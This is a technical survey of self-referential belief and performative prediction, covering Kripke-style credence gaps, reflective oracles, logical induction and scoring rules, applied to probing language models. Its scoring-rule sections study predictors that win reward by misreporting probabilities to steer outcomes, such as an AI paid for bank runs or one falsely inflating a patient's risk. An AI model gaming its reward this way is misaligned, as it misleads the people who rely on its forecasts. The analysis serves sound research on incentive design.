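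Suppose a fair coin lands heads in one world and tails in another, each with weight 0.5. "The coin lands heads" soon gets a lower and an upper probability of 0.5. The sentence π never becomes true or false in either world, so its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 1. "The coin lands heads or π is true" is true in the heads world and neither true nor false in the tails world, so its lower probability is 0.5 and its upper probability is 1.

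This approach inherits a drawback of the Kleene rules, which is that the probability of the logical truth "π or not π" also ranges from 0 to 1. Another drawback is that Introspection must be restated: if it is *true* that the probability of A is at least r, then the agent is certain of it. "True" here is Kripke's closed-off predicate. The probability of π is not at least 1/2, because its lower probability is 0. But the sentence stating this isn't true in Kripke's sense, so the agent needn't be certain of it, and the second line of the contradiction fails at its first step. The restated principle is consistent, but it leaves the agent uncertain of some facts about its own credences.

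A range is still more useful than no probability at all. Schechter derives a paradox from even weaker principles than Caie's, using the sentence "The rational credence in this sentence is 0". One possible response is that there is no rational credence in that sentence. Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* illustrates the problem with such gaps. Suppose someone offers you, for free, a bet that pays $1,000,000 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. You should accept, but if the claim has no probability, the bet has no expected value, so you can't use the usual decision rule to justify accepting. If the claim's probability is instead a range from 0 to 1, the expected value lies between $0 and $1,000,000, so you can't lose by accepting.

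Campbell-Moore also develops a version based on supervaluation, in which a *set* of probability functions represents the agent's beliefs. The set is stable if revising every function in it yields the same set. Revision turns a function that gives π probability 0 into one that gives it probability 1, and vice versa. The set of these two functions is therefore stable, although neither function is stable alone. Unlike the interval version, this one preserves the logical truth "π or not π", because every function in the set gives it probability 1.

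The usual tools for evaluating credences don't apply directly to sets of credence functions, because no single-number measure of inaccuracy makes every set come out best when judged by that set itself. Campbell-Moore suggests scoring each function separately and keeping the whole set of scores, but leaves open what it means to minimise such a set.

### Suspending judgment

Bowen reaches a similar answer by starting from the idea that some questions call for neither belief nor disbelief. An agent who tries out precise credences in π finds a reason to abandon each one. Bowen concludes that the agent should suspend judgment, and represents suspended judgment by a set of credences.

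Philosophers disagree about what such a set means. On one reading, every function in the set is an acceptable way to make the agent's vague attitude precise. Bowen instead treats suspension as a definite attitude and comparisons such as "A is at least as likely as B" as the basic form of belief. The set then represents the comparisons that hold under every function in it. An agent who suspends judgment about π doesn't regard π as more likely than, less likely than, or as likely as a coin landing heads.

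The difficulty, as with Kripke's theory, is that the new vocabulary allows "revenge" sentences, such as "At least one of my credences in this sentence is below 1/2". If the agent suspends judgment with a set that includes a credence below 1/2, the sentence is true. An agent who knows this should have only credence 1, but then the sentence is false. Bowen replies that it should be indeterminate which set of credences the agent has, and represents this by a set of sets. Another sentence can then be constructed about that indeterminacy, which requires a further level, and so on without end, as with Field's "determinately" operators.

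### When the reading is a single number

According to the interval theory, the set theory and Bowen's account, a rational agent has no single credence in claims like π. A researcher who interprets a probe's reading as the model's credence assumes that a single credence exists.

These are theories of rational belief, but a language model may not be rational, in which case a single reading may correctly measure an irrational belief. A researcher can also use a hidden probe to forecast the model's answers without assuming that the model has credences. The difficulty arises when the researcher wants to know what the model believes and the model handles a claim like π well.

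The theories give different reasons to distrust a reading of 0.5 for π. If the model follows Caie's criterion, 0.5 is correct, but a researcher who calculates its credence in not-π as 1 − 0.5 gets 0.5 instead of 1. Reading the credence in not-π separately would reveal the error. If the model keeps revising its credence as it reasons, readings at different tokens may alternate between 0 and 1, and their average of 0.5 is not the model's credence at any token. If its beliefs are the stable set of two functions, 0.5 is the midpoint between the two functions' different credences in π.

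Suspended judgment is the hardest to detect. The toy probe from the first section returns 0.5 for any activations halfway between its two averages, whether the model has a credence of exactly 1/2, suspends judgment or has no information about the claim. Bowen's emphasis on comparisons suggests a way to distinguish the first two cases. An agent with a credence of exactly 1/2 in π considers it more likely than an event with a chance of 0.4 and less likely than one with a chance of 0.6, while an agent who suspends judgment may make neither comparison. Probe readings can't reveal this difference, because any two numbers can be compared. A researcher would have to study the model's choices, for instance by offering it either a prize if π is true or the same prize with a known chance, and varying that chance.

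The problem can also spread to claims that don't mention the model. Hájek gives the example of someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a credence about his choice, he can't have one about her worrying either, because a credence about her worrying would fix his credence about the choice. Similarly, suppose a model is certain that a user will be annoyed if and only if it says yes. If it has no single credence that it will say yes, it also has no single credence that the user will be annoyed, even though that looks like an ordinary claim about another person.

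## Proofs that a consistent self-prediction exists

In the numerical examples so far, a correct reading failed to exist only when the feedback function f had a jump. If f is continuous, a correct reading always exists. Economists proved this for published forecasts in 1954. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, later proved related results for claims like π, where f has a jump. Those results require randomness, limited precision or enormous computing power, and they often establish something weaker than f(r) = r.

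### Forecasts that stay correct after publication

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not succeed, because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. A forecaster could publish a corrected forecast that allowed for people's reaction, but people would react to the correction too. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied that a correct published forecast of prices can still exist. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about elections that year, in the work that Scriven discussed. *Performative Prediction* recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which have no effect on events, from public ones, which may. The same distinction applies to readings of a model's beliefs, which may affect its outputs if they are shown to it but not if they are hidden.

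For a single number, the proof takes a few lines. Let g(r) = f(r) − r, the gap between the outcome and the prediction. Since f(r) is a probability,

$$g(0) = f(0) \ge 0, \qquad g(1) = f(1) - 1 \le 0$$

If g is 0 at either end, that end is a consistent value. Otherwise g is positive at 0 and negative at 1. If f is continuous, so is g, and a continuous function that goes from positive to negative must be 0 somewhere in between. At that point f(r) = r. On the graph, any continuous curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal.

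For the model that contradicts its display 80% of the time, g jumps from about 0.3 just below a display of 0.5 to −0.3 at 0.5, so it changes sign without ever being 0.

The philosopher Roger Buck thought the theorem was about a series of published forecasts, each corrected for the reaction to the last, that converges on the right value. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that he had misunderstood it. A correct forecast can exist without such convergence. For the smoothly contrary model, a display of 0.5 is correct, but plain revision moves away from it.

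An operator with a copy of the model can find a consistent value by repeatedly halving the range that contains one. If f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r, displaying 0.5 leads to a yes 70% of the time, which is above 0.5, so a consistent value lies between 0.5 and 1. Displaying 0.75 leads to 80%, which narrows the range to between 0.75 and 1. Displaying 0.875 leads to 85%, which is below 0.875, so the range becomes 0.75 to 0.875. Seven tests narrow the range to less than 0.01, whatever the slope of f. If the operator has to estimate each frequency from sampled answers, getting within 0.01 takes roughly 10,000 answers per test. If f jumps across the diagonal, halving may close in on the jump, where the error doesn't shrink.

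Economic forecasters can't run such tests. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that they would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each degree of belief has its own correct forecast. The correct forecast may therefore exist without anyone ever finding it.

Palacio-Vera's own model contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't, and the truth-teller is an extreme case of this.

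### Whether a model's response is continuous

Some critics of the 1954 proofs reject the assumption of continuity because they think it conflicts with what we know about social behaviour, and they conclude that the theorem rarely applies (*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*, 2023). In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

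For a language model, whether f is continuous depends on the setup. At temperature zero, f takes only the values 0 and 1, so it has a jump unless it is constant. Sampling the answers removes this obstacle. Even at temperature zero, it can help to display a prediction about many questions, such as "the model will say yes to 60% of these questions". If different questions flip from yes to no at different displayed percentages, the share of yeses changes in small steps, like the vote share in a large electorate.

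How the reading is given to the model also matters. If a researcher multiplies a fixed vector by r and adds the result to the activations, the chance of a sampled yes varies continuously with r, though perhaps very steeply, because the operations in a standard transformer are continuous. Models that send each token through only some of their parameters can be an exception, because a tiny change may change which parameters are used. If the researcher instead writes the reading as digits, "0.49" and "0.50" are different text, and the model may respond to them quite differently.

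A version of the proof still works for a finite set of displays. Suppose neighbouring displays differ by h, and f changes by at most δ between neighbours. Somewhere along the scale, g goes from 0 or above to 0 or below in a single step. That step lowers g by at most δ + h, so at least one of the two displays is off by at most (δ + h)/2. With two decimal places (h = 0.01) and δ = 0.03, some display is accurate to within 0.02.

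When a model is shown several readings at once, each may affect every answer. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent list of readings exists if f is continuous, and *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* uses the theorem for forecasts about several outcomes. However, halving no longer works, and a method that can only test one list after another may need a number of tests that grows exponentially with the number of readings shown.

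Developers who retrain a predictor on data that its own predictions have influenced face a similar problem. *Performative Prediction* shows that repeated retraining converges on a single stable predictor if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the predictor's parameters change, γ how sharply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the data. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable predictor by at most εβ/γ, a ratio that corresponds to the slope of f for a single display. The result doesn't require a predictor that would be perfect if its predictions were hidden, so it could cover an imperfect probe.

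### A theory that assigns probabilities to its own probabilities

The continuity proof doesn't apply to π, because π is constructed to have a jump. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed how a formal theory can handle such sentences without contradiction. Their draft was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the theory of AI agents. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate. Such a language can instead contain a symbol for its own probability function.

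Let ℙ be the function that assigns probabilities to sentences, and let P be the symbol for ℙ inside the language. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b, the reflection principle requires that

$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\big(a < P(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

If φ has probability 0.7, the theory assigns probability 1 to the claim that φ's probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also to the claim that it lies between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It doesn't have to assign probability 1 to the claim that φ's probability is exactly 0.7. If we replaced each < with ≤, it would have to, and the contradiction between Coherence and Introspection from the previous section would return.

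Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates the reflection principle with a sentence W, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the theory assigned W a probability above 0.3, it would be certain that W is false, and if it assigned one below 0.3, it would be certain that W is true, so ℙ(W) must be 0.3. This value is consistent because every interval around 0.3 that the principle applies to extends to both sides of it. The theory is certain that ℙ(W) is within any given positive distance of 0.3, but it assigns a 30% probability to ℙ(W) being slightly lower, which would make W true, and a 70% probability to its being 0.3 or slightly higher. A commenter on the post finds the loss of exact statements acceptable because programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

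To prove that such a function ℙ exists, the four researchers used Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that return a set of values. The contrary model at q = 0.8 shows how this helps. Suppose a display of 0.5 returned every value from 0.2 to 0.8 instead of only 0.2. The jump would become a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal at 0.5.

The proof maps each coherent probability function to the set of coherent functions that assign probability 1 to its values being within any positive margin of their actual values. Each set is nonempty and convex, and the map has a closed graph, so Kakutani's theorem implies that some function belongs to its own set. That function satisfies the reflection principle.

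The condition on limits depends on the strict inequalities. Suppose a sequence of functions gives φ the probabilities 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, with limit 0.5. If the principle used ≤, every function in the set for the limit would have to assign probability 1 to the statement that φ has a probability of at least 0.5. Every function in the earlier sets would have to assign that statement probability 0, so the set for the limit would not contain the limits of the earlier sets' members.

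Applying the principle to π gives a credence of 1/2. Alice is then coherent and almost certain of her own credence. But f(1/2) = 0, so her credence still isn't a consistent value. Under the theorem, her beliefs about her own beliefs are nearly accurate, but her belief about the promotion is as inaccurate as before.

The proof also gives no way to calculate ℙ, and a theory that satisfies the principle can't assign probability 1 to the general claim that it does. More than one function can satisfy the principle. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines an agent that can choose A, which pays 10 if a sentence G is false and nothing if it is true, or B, which always pays 5. G states that its own probability is below 0.1, so it gets a probability of 0.1 and A is worth 9. However, a function can also satisfy the principle while giving probability 0 to the agent choosing A, and a probability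 above 0.5 to G if the agent did choose A. The agent then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, which confirms the prediction.

### Oracles that answer at random

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, fill in the jump with actual randomness. They consider programs that can flip coins and consult an oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether the chance that M outputs 1 is greater than p. The oracle O is "reflective" if it follows these rules for every program that is sure to stop with an output of 0 or 1:

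- If the chance is above p, it answers 1.
- If the chance is below p, it answers 0.
- If the chance is exactly p, it may answer at random, with any probabilities.

Now let M ask the oracle about itself with p = 1/2 and output the opposite of the answer, so that M = 1 − O(M, 1/2). Let x be the chance that the oracle answers 1. Then M outputs 1 with chance 1 − x, and the first two rules give

$$1-x > \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; 1-x = 0$$

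$$1-x < \tfrac12 \;\Rightarrow\; x = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; 1-x = 1$$

Each line contradicts the assumption it starts from. So 1 − x must equal 1/2, which means the oracle answers 1 with probability 1/2. For any other threshold p strictly between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives x = 1 − p, and M outputs 1 with probability p.

On every run, M outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer. The oracle's answer is still correct, because the question was about M's chance of outputting 1, and when that chance is exactly 1/2 the rules allow either answer. With the contrary model, an operator could similarly flip a coin to decide whether the display reads "yes" or "no". A forecast of 1/2 is then correct for anyone who hasn't seen the coin, but it gives no information about which answer the model will produce. Someone who sees the display knows the model's answer for certain.

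For a finite list of questions, Fallenstein and colleagues derive the oracle from game theory. They assign a player to each question and let the player choose 1 or 0. The payoff for choosing 1 is the probability that M outputs 1, and the payoff for choosing 0 is p, so the player's best choice follows the oracle's rules. They add further players for programs that consult the oracle more than once. John Nash proved that if players may choose at random, every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by switching alone. The players' probabilities in such an equilibrium can serve as the oracle's.

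Agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their actions play an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of a game can be reached with some reflective oracle. A game with several equilibria therefore has several reflective oracles. The simplest example of more than one consistent oracle is the truth-teller, a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. The oracle is consistent if it answers 1 always, never or half the time.

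*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) shows that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program's estimates converge on the right probabilities, but nobody can calculate in general how long they will take to reach a given accuracy.

### Prices that converge on the threshold

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them day by day. Each probability is treated as the market price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.5. A series of prices is a "logical inductor" if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount.

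Suppose there is a new sentence every day, "my price today is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices of these sentences converge to p. If p = 0.8 and the price were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be true on each of those days, so a trader could buy a share for less than 79 cents each time and receive $1. If the price were instead above 0.81 on infinitely many days, the sentence would be false on those days, so a trader could sell shares for more than 81 cents and never pay anything out. Either strategy would make unlimited profits. The same argument works for any margin around 0.8, so the price must converge to 0.8.

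For the result to hold, Garrabrant and colleagues require the amount that a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the price. Without this restriction, a trader could buy a share whenever the price is below 0.8 and sell one whenever it is 0.8 or higher, and would profit every day, whatever the price. With it, the trader has to pass through a range of prices where it trades very little, and Brouwer's theorem shows that there is a price at which the traders as a group can't profit by more than a tiny amount.

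Each day's price is either below 0.8 or not, so that day's sentence is true or false, but the price is too close to 0.8 for the traders to tell which. The share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to around 80%.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain the result with a thought experiment that closely resembles using a probe. A friend with a high-precision brain scanner that can read your beliefs asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become very confident that the claim is true, you should expect the scanner to show more than 80%, so your confidence in the claim should drop. If you become fairly confident that it is false, your confidence in the claim should rise. As 10am approaches, your confidence moves back and forth in ever smaller steps, until it is so close to 80% that you can't tell which side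 of 80% the scanner will show.

Someone who sees the inductor's exact credence could win every bet against it at its own odds, like the trader that the theorem excludes. The inductor's 80% is therefore a good forecast only for observers who can't measure its credence precisely.

Actual probes are much less precise than the scanner. If a probe's calibration is off by 0.02, a reading of 0.79 doesn't show whether the model's credence is below 0.8. The researcher could instead ask about the claim "the probe will read below 0.8". That claim is either true or false, but which it is depends on the probe's formula, which the model may have no information about.

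Logical inductors also learn to estimate their own probabilities, with an error that shrinks over time, and they learn when not to rely on their later probabilities. Suppose a sentence states that the inductor will give that same sentence a probability below 0.5 on some future day. The inductor learns to assign almost no probability to the sentence being both true and given 0.5 or more on that day. It can therefore expect its later probability to be mistaken, as an outside observer can expect a contrary model's prediction to be.

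Unlike the proof of the reflection principle, this one comes with an algorithm that a computer could run in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. An inductor may handle the first million paradoxical sentences badly without violating any of the theorems.

### Predictors that belong to the world they predict

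Recent work applies these ideas to predictors that learn from experience. It builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that predicts a sequence of bits by averaging over all the hypotheses that a computer program can express, giving shorter programs more weight. The averaged prediction is not computable, so a process that uses it can fall outside those hypotheses.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes an earlier construction by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane in which every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it. The odd bits depend on the predictor's forecasts, and they can be chosen so that ordinary Solomonoff induction never fully learns the rule for the even bits. Kusum's version gives the hypotheses access to a reflective oracle. The resulting predictor is one of its own hypotheses, and so is anything a program can compute from its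 forecasts. Kusum proves that this predictor learns the rule however the odd bits are generated.

Kusum also proves that the predictor is calibrated in the long run on every sequence, including one that an opponent builds by reading its forecasts. Suppose the opponent makes the next bit 1 whenever the predicted probability of a 1 is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. If infinitely many forecasts were below 0.49, a 1 would follow each one, and the predictor would be badly calibrated in that range. The same argument rules out infinitely many forecasts above 0.51. The forecasts must therefore approach 1/2, though each one still misses the actual bit by about 1/2. Kusum's predictor receives each outcome before making its next forecast, and its average error converges to zero. The corresponding theorem for logical inductors guarantees in general only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

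*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else they will observe. Each agent considers many possible universes that contain the agent itself. An agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities if the true universe is among those it considers. This condition is hard to meet because the universe may contain other agents that are predicting this one. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents that meet it. Wyeth and colleagues had earlier used the same tool to build an agent with consistent beliefs about how it chooses actions.

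When an agent predicts itself and its surroundings together, its expectations about its own actions can change its other predictions. Suppose two copies of an AI must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The kind of agent Meulemans and colleagues describe treats its own cooperation as evidence that its copy will cooperate too, and may therefore cooperate.

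Meulemans and colleagues think these agents are a useful theoretical model of current AI systems, because foundation models also predict actions and observations together. But a trained network has no reflective oracle, and its training may not have covered a hypothesis close to the truth about itself. A consistent self-prediction may therefore exist for such a network even if training never produces it.

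## Which prediction a reward for accuracy favours

Suppose a consistent value exists, and a predictor that knows the feedback function f exactly is rewarded for accuracy. Its best report usually differs from the consistent value, because the predictor can also gain by making the outcome easier to predict.

### Why a proper score rewards honesty

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a score. Let y be 1 if the model says yes and 0 if it says no. The squared-error rule, which is the Brier score for a single claim, gives a report r a loss of (r − y)², so a report of 0.7 loses 0.09 after a yes and 0.49 after a no. If the chance of a yes is q, the expected loss is

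$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = (r-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so the predictor does best with r = q. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true chance, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Developers use it to train language models to predict existing text, which the predictions can't change.

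All strictly proper rules work in the same way. Let G(r) be the expected score of a report r that is exactly right. For squared error, G(r) = −r(1 − r), which is −0.25 at r = 0.5 and 0 at either end. If the report is r but the chance is q, the expected score is

$$S(r, q) = G(r) + G'(r)(q - r)$$

This is the height at q of the straight line that touches G at r. Since G curves upwards, the line lies below G everywhere except at r, so a wrong report always scores worse than a right one. But such a curve is highest at one or both ends. A correct forecast of a near-certainty can therefore score better than a correct forecast of a coin toss, which matters once the predictor can influence how likely the event is.

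### When the report changes the chance

Let f(r) = 0.3 + 0.2r. The consistent value solves r = 0.3 + 0.2r, so it is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. To find the best-scoring report, we replace q with f(r) in the expected loss:

$$L(r) = (r - f(r))^2 + f(r)(1 - f(r)) = 0.6r^2 - 0.4r + 0.3$$

The slope of L is 1.2r − 0.4, which is 0 at r = 1/3. After a report of 1/3, the true chance is 0.3 + 0.2/3, or about 0.367.

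| Report | True chance | Loss from inaccuracy | Loss from unpredictability | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.2344 | 0.2344 |
| 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.0011 | 0.2322 | 0.2333 |

The lower report is slightly wrong, but it moves the chance away from 0.5, which raises the reward by more than the error lowers it. The net gain is only 0.001, which noisy training might never pick up.

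Stronger influence makes the problem worse. With f(r) = 0.5 + 0.4r, the example from the first section, the expected loss is 0.2r² − 0.6r + 0.5, which falls until r = 1. The best report is therefore 100%, although the model then says yes only 90% of the time. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty when an outcome reported as certain doesn't happen, so the best report under that score is about 0.94, which makes the true chance about 0.88.

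### How inaccurate the best report can be

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of S(r, f(r)) must be 0 there. This gives

$$r - f(r) = f'(r)\,\frac{G'(r)}{G''(r)}$$

For squared error, the right-hand side is f′(r)(r − 1/2), so the best report is accurate only if it is exactly 1/2 or if small changes to it have no influence.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that such coincidences have probability zero if f is a random smooth function of a suitable kind. They also proved that for every strictly proper rule, there is some f for which a report that doesn't come true scores better than the only one that does. Their proof starts with f(r) = r, where every report comes true and some reports score better than others. Tilting f slightly can leave only one report that comes true, but it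 changes the scores only slightly, so a report that scored better than that one before still does.

The formula also implies that if the slope of f stays between −k and k, the best report is off by at most k/2 under squared error and about 0.22k under the logarithmic score. For k = 0.2, these limits are 0.1 and about 0.045. If k is below 1, the best report under squared error is also within k/(2(1 − k)) of the consistent value.

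A different rule can shrink the error further by making G′/G″ small. If G′(r) = e^{Kr}, this ratio is 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most k/K. In the example, K = 20 keeps the error below 0.01. But the penalty for a small misreport is proportional to G″(r), so it is about 28 times as large at a chance of 2/3 as at 1/2. Keeping the error below 0.001 requires K = 200, which makes the penalty about 300 trillion times as large at 2/3 as at 1/2. A model trained with this rule might predict chances near 1/2 very badly. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the strength of the incentive varies exponentially under every rule that guarantees such accuracy for two outcomes.

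With three or more outcomes, even this repair fails. For any limit on the slope of f, no proper rule can guarantee an error below a certain size, and for weak influence that size grows at least in proportion to the slope. This happens because many different forecasts now lie on a contour where G has the same value, and a report that errs along this contour loses very little. If that error makes the world more predictable, the predictor gains more than it loses.

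### Rules that remove the incentive

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies audits as a remedy. In its "drift" model, a forecast r moves the chance part of the way from its original value p towards r. In the example above, p = 0.375 and the chance moves a fifth of the way. If audits add an expected penalty of (r − p)², the best forecast under squared error rises from 0.333 to 0.359. Larger penalties bring it closer to 0.375, but no finite penalty makes it reach that value.

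Chan proposes giving every report the same score, so that only the audit cost depends on the report. The best report is then p. However, the audit must be sensitive to the report's distance from p, and the auditor may not know p. Chan also doubts that audit costs can be imposed on algorithms.

Publishing the chance p can also make it inaccurate. In Chan's "reversion" model, extreme forecasts push the chance towards 0.5. If p is 0.9, publishing 0.9 lowers the chance to about 0.64. Chan's rule therefore rewards a prediction that is accurate if kept hidden but may be wrong once published.

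Another solution is to remove the loss from unpredictability. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, do this by estimating the inaccuracy alone from repeated outcomes. With two independent answers y₁ and y₂ to the same display, their estimate simplifies to a product:

$$(y_1 - r)(y_2 - r), \qquad \text{with average value } (f(r) - r)^2$$

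A predictor that minimises this average reports a consistent value if one exists. In the example, the average is (0.3 − 0.8r)², which is 0 only when r = 0.375. An operator can easily sample a language model's answer twice with the same display, whereas a weather forecaster sees only one outcome for each day.

Other methods ask for predictions about each possible response to a forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care if a patient's predicted risk of death is above 70%. The actual risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it, so no single prediction is correct. The best-scoring prediction is exactly 70%, so the patient does not get the extra care.

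The hospital could instead ask for both the risk with care and the risk without it. Both questions have fixed answers, but the hospital can check only the prediction for the option it chooses. A predictor can falsely claim that the risk with care is above 90%, which leads the hospital to withhold care. The predictor's correct prediction of 90% without care then scores better than a correct prediction of 20% with care would have.

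Hudson's remedy is to use two predictors and reward each with its own score minus the other's. A more predictable outcome raises both scores equally, so the benefit cancels out, but a predictor still earns a higher reward by being more accurate than its rival. Hudson proved that if both predictors know the true probabilities and the decision maker follows a suitable rule, the decision maker chooses the best option in every equilibrium.

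Hudson also tested this on small networks in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, using training that took the predictions' influence into account. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the chosen actions but less accurate across all actions, while competition improved both kinds of accuracy. To imitate predictors with different information, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network so that the two predictions differed, and the results were very similar. The proof doesn't cover that case, and Hudson didn't test the method on language models.

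### Training that ignores the influence

Ordinary supervised training doesn't need any of these repairs to reach a consistent value. The developer shows a report r, observes the answer y and adjusts r to reduce (r − y)², treating y as given. On average, the slope that drives this adjustment is 2(r − f(r)), which is 0 only at a consistent value. The slope of the full expected loss has an extra term:

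$$L'(r) = 2(r - f(r)) + f'(r)(1 - 2r)$$

When the report is 0.375, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.05. Training that includes the second term lowers the report to 0.333, while training that omits it leaves the report at 0.375.

If the developer refits the predictor completely after each round, the reports follow the revision rule from the earlier section on revision sequences. Starting from 0.333, they move to 0.367, 0.373 and then 0.375. If the developer only adjusts the predictor slightly each round, the reports follow the partial steps in that section, so they also fail to settle on a consistent value where the slope of f is above 1. Oesterheld and colleagues obtained similar results for prediction markets in which each trader has little weight.

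Other training methods bring the incentive back. Reinforcement learning can try different reports and strengthen those that scored well, which rewards influence that raises the score as well as accuracy. A developer who compares many training setups and keeps the one with the best total score also rewards such influence, even if training within each setup does not. Hudson adds that a predictor might learn to search for high-scoring reports by itself. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that a trained model making new predictions may pursue a different objective from the one that training rewarded.

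### Choosing among several consistent values

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which a newspaper's AI predicts the probability that a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction, and the consistent values are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under squared error, the expected loss is 0.09 at 0.1 and 0.9, but 0.24 at 0.6. Because G curves upwards, the lowest or highest consistent value always scores best.

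Which of the two predictions the reward favours can depend on seemingly harmless details. Suppose the newspaper adds one point to the score whenever a bank run happens. The rule is still strictly proper, because the bonus doesn't depend on the report. But if the report influences the outcome, announcing 0.9 now earns 0.8 points more on average than announcing 0.1. The newspaper would be rewarding its AI for causing bank runs, even though the AI's predictions might all be accurate.

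Training that ignores influence doesn't reward one consistent value over another, so the starting value determines which one the model reaches. Because the slope of f is above 1 at 0.6, repeated revision leads to 0.1 from any start below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any start above it. Whoever sets the starting value therefore steers the outcome, as with the model that follows its display, and later accuracy checks won't reveal this influence.

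### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, proposes that a predictor should report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. Let f(C) be the chance of the event after the predictor reports the set C, and let f(∅) be the chance if it reports nothing. Someone who reads a set may narrow it down and act on part of it, so Heitzig considers the chances that result from every subset:

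$$F(C) = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}$$

A set C is self-consistent if F(C) = C, meaning that it contains exactly the chances that can result when readers act on some part of it. The operator F is monotone because a larger set has more subsets, so by the Knaster–Tarski theorem it has a least fixed point. Heitzig's predictor reports this set, which contains a single number if the report has no influence.

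Suppose f(r) = 0.3 + 0.2r and the chance is 0.35 when the display is blank. The first stage contains only 0.35. Displaying 0.35 leads to a chance of 0.37, displaying 0.37 leads to 0.374, and so on towards 0.375. If the predictor may report only intervals, the result is the interval from 0.35 to 0.375. Heitzig proves that the interval always runs from the chance without a report to the consistent value that revision reaches from there. The proof assumes that f is continuous and never falls as r rises, and that reporting a range never leads to a chance outside those that its individual values would lead to.

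Kripke's construction also starts from nothing, applies a monotone operator and stops at the least fixed point. But Kripke's lists grow as more sentences receive a truth value, while Heitzig's set grows as more chances become possible. The least fixed point therefore gives truth values to the fewest sentences in Kripke's theory, but gives the most specific self-consistent answer in Heitzig's. Unlike Kripke's construction, Heitzig's also requires knowing what happens without a report.

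The two give different results for the yes-or-no models from the section on Kripke. Suppose the last three models below output "no" instead of waiting when the display is blank.

| Model | Kripke's value if the model waits | Heitzig's smallest set |
|---|---|---|
| Says yes because the prompt tells it to | True | {1} |
| Repeats the display (truth-teller) | None | {0} |
| Says yes if the display shows anything (tautology-teller) | None | {0, 1} |
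| Contradicts the display (liar) | None | {0, 1} |

Responses to a blank display can make Kripke's jump retract a value, but F remains monotone. The liar therefore gets a correct report, although "0 or 1" doesn't indicate which answer will come. For the truth-teller, the result is whatever the model does by default. The tautology-teller's set is wider than necessary, since displaying "yes" would have been correct. It includes 0 because every self-consistent set must contain f(∅). This requirement is odd because Heitzig rejects asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, on the grounds that somebody will.

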